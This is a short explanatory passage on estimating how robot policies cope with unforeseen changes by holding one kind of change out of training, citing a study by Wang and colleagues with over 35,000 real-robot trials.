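Developers can estimate how well a robot will handle unforeseen changes by leaving one kind of change out of training and then testing on it. For example, they could train with new backgrounds and lighting but keep blur for the test, then repeat this with a different change left out. The worst result is a better guide to performance under an unforeseen change than a test on conditions the robot has already practised, though the change may be unlike any that were tested. Wang and colleagues ran more than 35,000 trials on real robots and still say that their results don't establish that a robot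 is safe to deploy. They plan to work on detecting uncertainty and on fallback behaviour for when the policy can't cope.
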